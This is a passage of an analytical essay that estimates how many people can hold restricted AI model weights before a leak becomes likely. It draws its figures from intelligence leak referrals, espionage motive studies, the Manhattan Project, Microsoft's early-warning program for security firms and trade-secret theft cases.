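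One leaker can cause several referrals. The NSA made two on 6 June 2013, the day The Guardian published its first story from Edward Snowden's documents. A single referral can also cover several leakers. The Drug Enforcement Administration made only one after USA Today described the agency's secret surveillance programme in 2015, though the newspaper had interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials.

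Some leakers may not have had a clearance. The president and members of Congress can see classified information without one. A former CIA official told The Intercept that agency officials largely blamed the House Intelligence Committee for leaks of CIA material. Any leaks by the committee's members would count towards the referrals, but the headcount would not include those members.

These errors partly offset one another, but the headcount is a larger problem. In 2019, 30% of people with clearances had no access to classified information, because they only needed to be ready for a job that might require it. Leaving them out raises that year's rate from 17 to 24 per million. Many of the rest probably handle routine material that no journalist or foreign government would want. If only one cleared person in ten regularly sees something worth leaking, and those people are responsible for all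 the leaks, their rate is about 120 per million. Because every holder in a tier has the valuable file, this higher rate would apply to the whole tier, and the limit of 4,200 people would fall to 420.

On the other hand, an intelligence analyst may have access to thousands of secrets, so the chance that the analyst leaks a particular one is lower than the chance that the analyst leaks any at all. But journalists and spies want some secrets more than others, and the weights of a dangerous model would be among those they want most.

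### Espionage cases

Referrals mostly concern leaks to the press. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has produced a separate series of studies on spying. The Defense Department founded PERSEREC in 1986, after the Navy radioman John Walker was found to have spied for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who spied, tried to spy or committed related offences. Most were convicted, but Herbig also includes people who defected, died before trial or received immunity, if the evidence was clear.

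Of the 209, 67 began in 1990 or later. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of 3.2 million cleared people in 1993, and the number peaked at 5.15 million 20 years later. Assuming an average of 4 million over 26 years, or 104 million holder-years, the rate was 0.64 per million per year, about a twentieth of the rate for leak referrals. The rate was higher in the 1980s, when 74 people began. If 4.5 million people had clearances then, it was about 1.6 per million per year.

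The estimate for the period since 1990 could be too high or too low. Herbig's total inflates the rate for cleared people because it includes people without clearances, whose share has grown, as well as export control violations, thefts of trade secrets and a few leaks to the press. The press leaks also make the two rates overlap slightly. Only 78% of the recent group committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, passing national security information to a foreign government. But Herbig thinks some cases remain undiscovered, and the most recent spies have had the least time to be caught. Spies, unlike people who talk to newspapers, try to keep the leak itself secret. A holder who sold a model's weights to a foreign intelligence service would have the same reason to keep quiet.

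### Why people did it

PERSEREC's staff coded each person's motives from press reports, court records and books. Many people had several motives. The table gives each motive's share of all motives recorded for people who began in that period.

| Motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Divided loyalties | 17% | 14% | 22% |
| Resentment, usually about work | 17% | 17% | 15% |
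| Ingratiation (wanting to please or help someone) | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| Recognition or ego | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| Thrills | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Coercion | 7% | 2% | 2% |

Herbig also recorded each person's main motive. Money was the main motive for 63% of those who began spying in the 1980s but only 37% of those who began later. Another 35% of the later group acted mainly from divided loyalties, which include attachment to another country and ideology, such as communism or support for a terrorist group. More than two-thirds of the later group received no payment. Coercion, such as blackmail, was the main motive for five people before 1980 and for nobody since.

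Herbig attributes the rise of divided loyalties partly to easier travel and communication and to the growing number of people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. The rise also occurs because the later cases include more kinds of offence, so the table does not isolate changes in the behaviour of cleared staff. The coding of motives is subjective. Spies tend to describe their motives favourably after they are caught, and a psychiatrist who interviewed three who had wanted money concluded that their underlying motive was fear of failure.

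In one of Herbig's cases, the leaker had several motives. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese contact, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, and paid for his meals, trips and gambling. Bergersen hoped for a lucrative job after retirement, and Kuo offered him a partnership in a consulting firm. Bergersen believed Kuo's claim that the documents were going to Taiwan and gave him secret information about US military sales to the island. Someone who wanted a restricted protein model could approach a researcher in the same way, with conference invitations, a promised job and a plausible story about a laboratory in a friendly country.

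### Teixeira and Snowden

Jack Teixeira, a Massachusetts Air National Guardsman with a top-secret clearance, maintained computer systems at an intelligence unit. In 2022 he began posting classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to a small group of online friends on Discord, apparently to impress them. No foreign government recruited him, and he does not seem to have intended the documents to go further, but members of the group reposted them and they spread across the internet. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

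Snowden also looked after computer systems, as a contractor for the NSA. He believed the agency was spying on the public on a scale that people had a right to know about, so he copied a large number of documents and gave them to journalists. He expected to lose his career and perhaps his freedom. Within days of the first story, he publicly identified himself as the source. He has since lived in Russia, beyond the reach of US prosecutors.

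The prospect of being traced might have deterred Teixeira if he had taken it seriously, but it could not have deterred Snowden, who intended to reveal his name. Similarly, fingerprinting each copy of the weights would not deter a researcher who released a model on principle and was willing to admit it.

Both men could read far more than their work required because they ran the systems where other people kept secrets. The administrators of a university cluster that stores restricted weights have similar access, and nobody has vetted them for the tier.

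### Which motives vetting can detect

US agencies judge clearance applicants against 13 guidelines listed by the Congressional Research Service. These include finances, foreign influence and preference, allegiance, criminal conduct, drugs, alcohol, sexual behaviour and psychological conditions. The guidelines fit well with some of the motives Herbig describes. Debts appear in credit records, investigators can check foreign relatives and business interests, and several guidelines concern secrets that a blackmailer might use.

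Other motives leave less evidence. Resentment usually develops after someone has started the job. A wish to please friends or win recognition is so common that rejecting everyone who has it would exclude most scientists. Resentment, ingratiation and recognition together made up 25% of the motives before 1980 and 45% from 1990 onwards. Vetting may have caused some of this shift, if agencies now reject more people with obvious debts or foreign loyalties. Outsiders cannot tell, because ODNI blacked out the intelligence agencies' rejection rates in its published report.

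Sincere disagreement with a rule is just as hard to detect. An interviewer might ask whether an applicant thinks scientific models should be public, but many honest researchers would say yes and still respect the licence. Snowden had a clearance and a good work record, and nothing in his finances or foreign contacts would have revealed that he was going to leak.

Vetting can miss even the motives it is designed to catch. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, began writing paid reports for Kuo's Chinese contact in the late 1990s. In 2001 Fondren took a Pentagon job and regained a top-secret clearance, although he had already travelled to China with Kuo and met the contact. He kept supplying reports until 2008.

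Agencies have been replacing the reinvestigations they did every few years with continuous vetting, in which computers check records and raise an alert when, for example, police arrest someone with a clearance. This helps detect debts and crimes that arise after a person is cleared. It would not detect an employee's growing anger at a manager, so colleagues also have to be attentive. Teixeira's superiors had noticed him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

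The standard investigation for a top-secret clearance costs $5,410, and in 2019 the fastest 90% of top-secret cases took 172 days on average. Investigating 1,000 researchers would cost $5.4 million and delay their work by almost six months, while Google aims to answer requests for AlphaFold 3 in two or three working days. The expense could be justified for a tier of a few dozen people with access to a very dangerous model. People in a large tier would probably get only a check of identity and affiliation, which would detect almost none of the motives in the table.

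### The unilateralist's curse

Leaks can happen even if everyone with access is honest and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. If each member acts on personal judgement, the group will take the action more often than it should. The person who most overrates the benefit decides for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone who overrates it badly. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have overpaid because every other bidder valued the item less.

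Suppose that releasing a model's weights would do more harm than good. Each holder estimates the net benefit of release, with estimates normally distributed around the true value, and releases the weights if their estimate is positive. If the true net harm is twice the standard deviation of the estimates, each holder has a probability q = 2.3% of mistakenly judging release beneficial. The chance that at least one of N independent holders makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same formula as for leaks in a single year.

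| Holders | Chance of release if the harm is twice the typical error | If the harm is three times the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 21% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 74% |

With 100 holders, 97 or 98 will typically judge correctly that releasing the weights would be harmful, but at least one of the others will probably release them. Character checks cannot prevent this because nobody in the example has a bad character. The risk also depends on how obvious the harm is. Holders of a model trained on dangerous pathogens should rarely misjudge the harm, but many people who had LLaMA thought its restrictions were pointless.

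Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference, lists three ways to follow it. The group can adopt a procedure for deciding together, discuss the question before anyone acts, or make it a norm for members to defer to the others.

In the example with the smaller harm, the chance that at least one of 11 holders releases the weights is 22% if they act alone, but less than one in ten million if they follow a majority vote. Discussion can help even without a vote. If it halves everyone's typical error, the risk with 100 holders falls from 90% to about 0.3%. These figures assume that the holders' errors are independent. If all of them have been misled by the same paper, a vote will not correct the error.

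Conformity also has costs. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without permission and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Snowden's supporters would say that NSA employees would never have voted to expose the surveillance. This is a good objection when a group is hiding its own wrongdoing, because its members are then poor judges of whether the public should know. It is weaker for model weights, because a researcher who finds that a developer has concealed a danger can publish the test results or go to a regulator, and rarely needs to release the weights.

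An operator could let holders argue for wider release before a panel that includes outsiders and must answer within a set time. Holders who think a restriction is wrong would then have an alternative to uploading the model. But the panel could not stop someone who lost the argument from leaking weights they still had, and it would not have interested Teixeira, who did not leak to improve the world.

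### Compartments and the Manhattan Project

Cleared people are supposed to read only the information at their clearance level that they need for their work, a rule known as need-to-know. For the most sensitive material, agencies add compartments with stricter eligibility standards. Sensitive compartmented information concerns intelligence sources and methods, and special access programmes protect individual projects. These restrictions limit how many people can leak a secret and how much each person can leak.

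The Manhattan Project applied this rule to a workforce that peaked at about 125,000 people in 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each of them to know only what the job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women at control panels kept needles within a set range without knowing that the machines were separating uranium for an atomic bomb. Even if one of them had told a Soviet agent everything she knew, the agent would have learned little about how to build a bomb.

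The rule was harder to apply at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. They had to combine results from physics, chemistry and explosives, so the director, Robert Oppenheimer, let them discuss the work across divisions despite Groves's misgivings. At least four people there passed information to the Soviet Union. They included the physicists Klaus Fuchs, who gave a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Theodore Hall, who was 19. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Hall later said he had feared what would happen if only one country had the weapon, which makes him a fairly clear example of a unilateralist, whether or not he was right.

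The estimated leak rate depends heavily on who counts as a holder. If the whole project had an average of 100,000 workers for three years, its five known spies (the four at Los Alamos and George Koval, who worked at other sites) amount to about 17 per million workers per year. If Los Alamos had an average of 3,000 staff for two and a half years, its four spies amount to 530 per million per year, or 0.05%. The rate among people close to the central secret was therefore about 30 times the rate for the whole workforce, although the headcounts are rough and wartime communism has no exact equivalent now. At 0.05% per person per year, an operator who accepts a 5% risk of a leak could admit fewer than 100 people for one year.

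Most research with weights resembles the work at Los Alamos more than the work at Oak Ridge. A model runs only if all its parts are present, so a laboratory with a tenth of the file cannot test the model's predictions or train it further. But someone studying one layer of a network might need only that layer and recordings of its inputs, and an operator can withhold the training data and code from people who don't need them. A biologist who wants to run a protein model on a local computer still needs the whole file, which is all a thief would want.

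Compartments can still limit how many models one person can leak. Suppose an operator has ten restricted models and 500 researchers, and p is 0.1% per year. If every researcher receives every model, there is a 39% chance that someone leaks within a year, and that person could publish all ten. If each researcher receives only the one model their project needs, with 50 people per model, the chance of some leak is still 39%. But each leaker can publish only one model, and the chance that any particular model leaks is 4.9%. Level 4 of the NTI framework comes close to this by requiring a specific project that needs the tool.

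### Monitoring and penalties

Cleared staff leak at a low rate, but their employers monitor them. Paul Rosenzweig, a former federal prosecutor, told The Intercept that agency computers record when someone opens or prints a document and that cameras follow employees around the building. Cleared people also sign a nondisclosure agreement before receiving any secrets, and they can go to prison for breaking it. Bergersen was sentenced to nearly five years and Fondren to three.

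A researcher who downloads weights to a university computer usually faces neither monitoring nor the threat of prison. The operator cannot see who opens the file, and the university may not record it. If the researcher passes on a copy, the operator can withdraw access to future models and perhaps sue for breach of the licence. OpenAI's GPT-2 partners did accept unlimited liability, but there were only four of them. Even if researchers have fewer reasons to leak than NSA staff, it would be unwise to assume that they will leak as rarely as people who could go to prison. The referral rate is also of little use for estimating the risk from hackers and badly configured servers, which could release the weights without the holder having any motive to leak.

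Government leakers are less likely to be punished than the long sentences suggest. The Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (2010) reports that from 2005 to 2009, agencies made 183 leak referrals, and the FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects. Agencies made at least 334 referrals between 2017 and the third quarter of 2020, while the Trump administration prosecuted eight people for leaks to the press. The Justice Department told Congress that referrals most often lacked a list of everyone with authorized access, without which an investigation cannot start. A former senior FBI official told The Intercept that often too many people have access for investigators to narrow down the suspects.

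The number of holders can therefore affect p as well as the number of people p applies to. A leaker is an obvious suspect if only ten others know the secret, but may reasonably expect to escape detection if 10,000 do. Fingerprinting each recipient's copy of the weights could narrow the search to one recipient. If that recipient has put the file on a shared cluster, though, investigators would still need a complete list of the people who could copy it.

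## Microsoft's early warnings to vetted security firms

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft tells approved security firms about flaws in its software shortly before it publishes patches. Member firms sign a contract to keep the details private. There are about 100 of them, so investigators have a short list of suspects when something leaks. A tier for restricted model weights would also give something valuable to a known list of vetted organizations. MAPP has had one confirmed leak since it began in 2008. Microsoft has also investigated whether MAPP leaks preceded two major hacking campaigns, in 2021 and 2025.

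### Members, rules and notice

Microsoft normally publishes patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, and attack customers who haven't installed the patch yet. Security firms can block many of these attacks if they know what to look for. Sourcefire, an early member of the warning program, used to need about eight hours to understand a flaw, write code that exploited it and build a way to detect attacks on it. With Microsoft's advance details, this took about two hours, according to Microsoft (2009).

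By July 2009, 47 firms had joined the program. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Investigates Whether Leaked ‘Proof of Concept’ Attack Code Contributed to Exchange* put membership at 80 firms in March 2021, including about 10 in China. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reported at least 19 Chinese firms among roughly 100 members.

Members must sell products that protect Microsoft's customers and may not sell attack tools. Microsoft also requires them to show that they can keep its data safe, and to report 10 and 30 days after each release on how they used it. It can suspend or expel firms that do too little. A weights tier could copy this rule, because a holder who never uses the file adds risk without benefit.

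Ordinary members used to get 24 hours' notice. In 2013, a year after the confirmed leak, Microsoft promised selected members three business days (Microsoft's *Announcing the 2013 MSRC Progress Report featuring MAPP expansions*, 2013). It later extended this to five days. Dustin Childs, who wrote that announcement and now works for the security firm Trend Micro, says the first details go out two weeks before the patch (SC Magazine UK's *Microsoft SharePoint Compromise Pinned on Potential Leak*).

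### The 2012 leak

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Two days later it learned that someone had published proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it. The code could crash a computer but not take it over. According to Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012), the code's details appeared to match what the company had sent to MAPP members.

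Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognized part of the code. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it included a packet of data he had written and sent to the Zero Day Initiative, which had passed the flaw on to Microsoft. The packet was an accidental fingerprint, like the download link in the LLaMA torrent, but it could not identify the member responsible because everyone in the chain had received the same one.

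Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese member, had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the programme. Microsoft declined to give further details, so outsiders don't know whether the firm's managers approved the leak or whether the code got out before the patch. The journalist Ryan Naraine recalls in Security Conversations warning in 2008 that a rogue employee at a member firm might have access to unpatched flaws.

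### Suspicions over Exchange and SharePoint

In early January 2021, hackers began exploiting flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. In late February, Microsoft sent some MAPP members proof-of-concept code for the flaws. A second wave of attacks began a few days later, on about 28 February, using tools that resembled this code. Microsoft had planned to publish the patch on 9 March but brought it forward to 2 March. The attacks compromised at least 30,000 organizations in the United States.

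The January attacks cannot have come from a MAPP leak, because Microsoft had not yet told members about the flaws. The second group of hackers might have copied the first group's methods. But Krebs on Security's *A Basic Timeline of the Exchange Mass-Hack* (2021) notes reports that hackers had used the exact exploit a researcher had sent to Microsoft, which would suggest a leak from the researcher, Microsoft or its partners. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese members. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed that either was responsible.

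In the 2025 case, a researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking competition in Berlin in May. Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Childs in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. At least three Chinese hacking groups were exploiting the flaw by 7 July, the day before the patch was due. The campaign breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

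These dates match notice periods of two weeks, five days and one day. If a member leaked the details, it probably received them in June or on 3 July, since the last group had only hours to pass them on. But the hackers may have found the flaw themselves, or learned of it from someone else who knew about the Berlin demonstration. Microsoft investigated and said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

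### A leak rate per member

If membership grew steadily between the published counts, MAPP accumulated about 1,160 member-years from October 2008 to August 2025. The programme continued after its confirmed leak, so the leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the member-years. The last column shows how many members an operator could admit for one year with a 5% risk of a leak.

| Leaks counted | Leak rate per member per year | 95% confidence range | Most members for one year |
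|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 only | 0.09% | 0.002–0.48% | 59 |
| 2012, 2021 and 2025, one member each | 0.26% | 0.05–0.76% | 19 |
| The same, with two members in 2021 | 0.34% | 0.09–0.88% | 14 |

The highest rate in the table is about 400 times the lowest. An operator could admit more than 2,300 members at the lowest rate, but only five at the highest. Even the highest rate may be too low, because a member that quietly told an intelligence service about a flaw might never come under suspicion. The confirmed rate is close to the 0.07% estimated from OPT-175B, but each estimate depends on a single leak. These rates are per organization, as with miqu's customers, so an operator cannot apply them to individual researchers.

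An average also doesn't show how members differ. If about 10 members were Chinese throughout, they account for 170 of the member-years, and the 2012 leak alone gives them a rate of 0.6% a year. The other members have no known leak in about 990 member-years, which puts their rate below 0.3% by the rule of three. This is weak evidence of a difference, because a single leak would have a 15% chance of coming from a Chinese member even if all members were equally risky. If both suspected leaks also came from Chinese members, all three would be unlikely to have done so by chance. But those firms were suspected partly because the hackers were Chinese, so the suspicions are not independent evidence against them.

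Since 2021, China has required firms to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Research by Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne found that China's foreign intelligence service can read these reports. The Wire China found that 12 of the 19 Chinese members of Microsoft's program were also registered as supporting a flaw database that the intelligence service runs. Ten of the 12 were in the database's top category, which requires submitting at least 20 flaws a year, three of them critical.

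A firm in this position could leak by obeying the law, even if its staff are honest. The firms' risks are also linked, because one government could obtain the same details from any of the 19. If it did so routinely, expelling 18 of them would hardly reduce the chance of a leak, but the model that assumes independent risks would predict a large reduction.

### How a short protection period raises the limit

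Microsoft needs to keep a flaw secret only until its customers have installed the patch, so the protection period T is days or weeks. Weights may need protection for years. Because the limit on members is inversely proportional to T, a short period raises it sharply. With a tolerance of 5%, the confirmed MAPP rate of 0.0862% a year, and a protection period of D days, the limit is

N ≤ 365 × 0.0513 / (0.000862 × D) ≈ 21,700 / D

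| Protection period | Most members, 2012 leak only | Most members, three leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3,100 | 1,030 |
| 30 days | 720 | 240 |
| 1 year | 59 | 19 |
| 5 years | 11 | 3 |

At the confirmed rate, a programme of 100 firms has less than a 1% chance of leaking a secret that must be kept for 30 days. If the same firms had to protect a file for five years, the chance would be 35%. Microsoft can therefore reasonably share early warnings with a group of firms so large that giving them all model weights would be reckless.

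Microsoft runs the risk again every month with new flaws. Over five years, MAPP would be as likely as the tier to have at least one leak. But a MAPP leak exposes only the flaws the member has been told about, which Microsoft can fix before continuing the programme, while a leak of weights exposes the one file the tier was meant to protect.

The need to protect against a flaw can outlast the notice period. On 12 March 2021, ten days after the Exchange patch, 82,000 servers still lacked it. In the SharePoint attacks, hackers stole cryptographic keys they could use later, so installing the patch was not enough to keep them out (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day*, 2025).

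The estimate of p also depends on the choice of T. The table is based on each flaw being worth attacking for about a month, so with monthly releases a member always has something worth leaking. But if Sourcefire could work out an attack in less than eight hours without Microsoft's help, skilled hackers presumably can too. Advance details may be useful to them only until the patch comes out.

With 24 hours' notice, a member would then have something worth leaking on only 12 days a year. The 1,160 member-years would shrink to 38. One leak in 38 member-years is a rate of 2.6% a year, not far below the 3.6% estimated from LLaMA. At that rate, an operator could let only one organization hold the weights for a year, instead of 59. MAPP is therefore much better evidence of how well organizations keep a secret for a day than for years.

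### Microsoft's responses and their use for weights

Expulsion worked fairly well against DPTech. The firm stopped receiving details of later flaws, and the details it already had became less useful as customers installed the patches. An operator that shares restricted weights can also deny a careless holder future models and demand that it delete the current one, but the operator usually cannot check that every copy is gone.

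After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft limited what it gives to members in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government. These members no longer receive proof-of-concept code, only a more general written description. Microsoft first said it would send this together with the patch, but its 2026 rules give these members six hours' notice. A firm can wait until the patch is public and still meet China's 48-hour deadline. With five days' notice, it would have had to report the flaw before the patch came out.

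These limits make it harder for the affected firms to protect their customers. Six hours would have been enough for Sourcefire to deal with one flaw. But Microsoft issued 92 security bulletins in the year to June 2013, or about eight a month, and at two hours each, a month's bulletins would take 16 hours. Microsoft still chose to keep Chinese firms in the programme, and several were on its public list of members in November 2026.

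An operator can apply similar limits to weights only before handing them over, because it cannot change a copy that an organization already holds. It could offer a riskier organization hosted access or a less capable version of the model. It could also delay the handover until comparable models are about to become public, which would shorten T for that organization's copy. An applicant's legal duties also matter at this stage, and Microsoft now asks firms to disclose any obligation to report flaws to others.

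Microsoft responded to the second wave of Exchange attacks by publishing the patch a week early, which let customers protect themselves against flaws that hackers were already exploiting. An AI developer would find this response even harder to copy, because no update it releases can disable leaked weights.

MAPP gives firms longer notice after they have built a good record, and that practice would suit a weights tier better. An operator could start new applicants on hosted access and give the weights only to those who need them and have used the hosted version responsibly.

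## Trade secrets: what happens as more people are told

Companies share recipes, designs and source code under non-disclosure agreements much like the one Microsoft's MAPP members sign. An owner can tell thousands of people a trade secret under such agreements and keep its legal rights, because each agreement is valid no matter how many other people have signed one. But each additional person who is told the secret raises the chance of a leak.

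### What the law protects

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has economic value because it is not generally known or easy to find out, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, concludes that the weights of leading models comfortably qualify. It finds the case less clear for a model's answers, which users of a hosted model might collect to train a copy. The European Union's Directive 2016/943 sets almost the same conditions but requires the value to be commercial. A pathogen model that a charity restricts only because it is dangerous might therefore qualify less easily than a chatbot.

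Neither law limits how many people may know a secret. US courts often use a list of factors that the American Law Institute published in 1939, which includes how widely people inside and outside the business know the information. A large number of people is evidence that the information may no longer be secret, but it matters more whether they have a duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that owners who disclose a secret to people with no such duty lose their property right in it. Weights shared with 5,000 recipients could keep their legal protection if every recipient had signed a licence imposing that duty, while a developer that sent the file to one acquaintance without an agreement might lose protection.

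Trade secret protection also ends once a secret is widely public. In the 1990s, film and electronics companies licensed a secret method of encrypting DVDs to many manufacturers. A program that broke the encryption appeared online in 1999, and a co-author had reportedly worked out the method from one licensee's software. The licensing body sued people who reposted the program, but in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004) a California appeals court rejected an injunction against one of them because the information had already spread widely.

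The court added that an obscure or brief posting does not necessarily destroy secrecy. By that reasoning, Meta might still have had a trade secret in OPT-175B long after losing any it had in LLaMA, because the apparent copy of OPT-175B attracted only six likes. This would help Meta in court, but it would not stop anyone who found the OPT folder from downloading the weights.

### Whom owners sue

David Almeling and colleagues produced two statistical studies of US trade secret cases. They read written court decisions and recorded features such as who the defendant was and how the owner had protected the secret. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling, Snyder, Sapoznikow and colleagues, 2010) covered 121 cases from 2008 and 273 from 1950 to 2007. The companion study covered state appeals from 1995 to 2009. Aber Law Firm also produced a *Survey of 358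 Trade Secret Cases*.

The defendant was an employee or business partner of the trade secret's owner in over 85% of the federal cases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Just the Stats Please*, and in 93% of the state cases, according to the firm's *Just the Stats Please Round II*. The miqu leak fits this pattern, since the leaker worked for one of Mistral's customers.

Both studies found that confidentiality agreements were the most important factor when courts decided whether an owner had taken reasonable measures. The studies include only secrets that led to a dispute, so they can't show whether people who sign agreements leak less often. An agreement also doesn't guarantee that the owner will win. Littler, a law firm that advises employers, notes that owners had a poor record in the state appeals.

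A researcher cannot calculate a leak rate per person from lawsuits without knowing how many people hold trade secrets and how many thefts never reach a court, and nobody counts either. Some owners never notice a theft, and others settle before a judge writes a decision. Owners also cannot sue hackers they cannot identify, so the studies probably overstate the share of thefts by employees and partners. Even an accurate share would not give a leak rate, because a share of 93% would stay at 93% if every kind of theft became ten times as common.

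Industry Today's *The Rise of Trade Secret Litigation* counts more than 1,550 federal suits in 2025. Assuming each suit concerned one real theft by one person, the table shows the leak rate under different guesses about the missing numbers. It also shows how many people could hold a secret for one year if its owner accepted a 5% risk of a leak.

| People who know a valuable trade secret | Share of thefts that lead to a federal suit | Leak rate per person per year | Most holders for one year |
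|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | All | 0.00155% | 3,300 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 | 0.155% | 33 |
| 10 million | All | 0.0155% | 330 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1.55% | 3 |

The same number of lawsuits could therefore occur with a limit of three people or 3,300. It is also unclear why federal cases doubled between 1988 and 1995 and again by 2004. People may have stolen more secrets, companies may have told more people, or owners may have become more willing to sue.

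### Thefts at Google and xAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, its custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department's list does not include model weights. While still at Google, Ding was founding an AI company in China, and he told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

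A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported a sentence of one year less a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution. By October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

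The other case concerns Xuechen Li, one of the first 20 or so engineers at Elon Musk's xAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Li copied confidential files from a work laptop on 25 July 2025, the day Li received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. Li allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, then deleted browser history and system logs. Li resigned three days later and had already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says that Li admitted the theft in writing and that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars. The company counts model weights among its trade secrets, but Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the alleged theft as one of source code.

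On 2 September 2025, a judge barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. There appears to be no public final judgment against Li. xAI also sued OpenAI, which had hired several of its staff. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that the court dismissed this suit in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI received the stolen material or encouraged anyone to take it. The court dismissed the suit again in June and did not let xAI amend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

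By its own account, xAI had taken many of the measures a court would look for, including background checks, security training and encrypted laptops. Li had agreed to return and delete everything on leaving, and signed a certificate to that effect a week after the alleged copying. These steps strengthen xAI's case against Li, but they did not prevent the alleged copying.

Both engineers copied or downloaded files shortly before leaving. *The Rise of Trade Secret Litigation* describes this as typical, with most attempts falling between an employee's job interviews and last day. If holders of weights behave similarly, turnover matters as well as headcount. Fifty doctoral students who each keep a model for one year and ten staff scientists who each keep it for five both add up to 50 holder-years, but the students account for five times as many departures. An operator could require universities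 to report departures in advance and close the person's access before the last day, but this would not prevent earlier copying, such as Ding's uploads.

### Quiet thieves and public leakers

Nobody has accused Ding or Li of publishing anything. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the files, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. This was the defence's account, but it fits the usual motive for stealing a trade secret. Someone who hopes to start a company with a rival's technology gains little if every other company has it too. Many thefts therefore add only one unauthorized holder or one competitor.

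Someone who leaks weights may want as many people as possible to have them. Whoever posted the LLaMA torrent gave up any exclusive advantage at once, as did whoever uploaded miqu. Few people in trade secret cases have this motive, so the cases are a poor guide to how often an enthusiast will release a popular model. On the other hand, many of the accused in these cases stood to profit from a new job or business, while a biologist with a non-commercial licence for a protein model usually has less to gain.

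How much an operator should worry about leaks that stay private depends on the danger the model poses. Suppose the leak rate is 0.1% per holder per year and only one leak in ten becomes public. An operator who accepts a 5% risk of a leak could admit 51 people for a year if every leak counts, or 513 if only public leaks count. The higher limit might be reasonable for a language model whose main risk is misuse by the general public. For a pathogen model, the nine private leaks could be worse than the public one if the thieves chose buyers who wanted to do harm.

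A market for such thefts already exists. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes American sanctions on Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian whose company, Operation Zero, brokered secrets stolen from a US firm. A private copy can also become public later if it is stolen again or if its owner no longer has a reason to keep it exclusive.

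### Ideas and files

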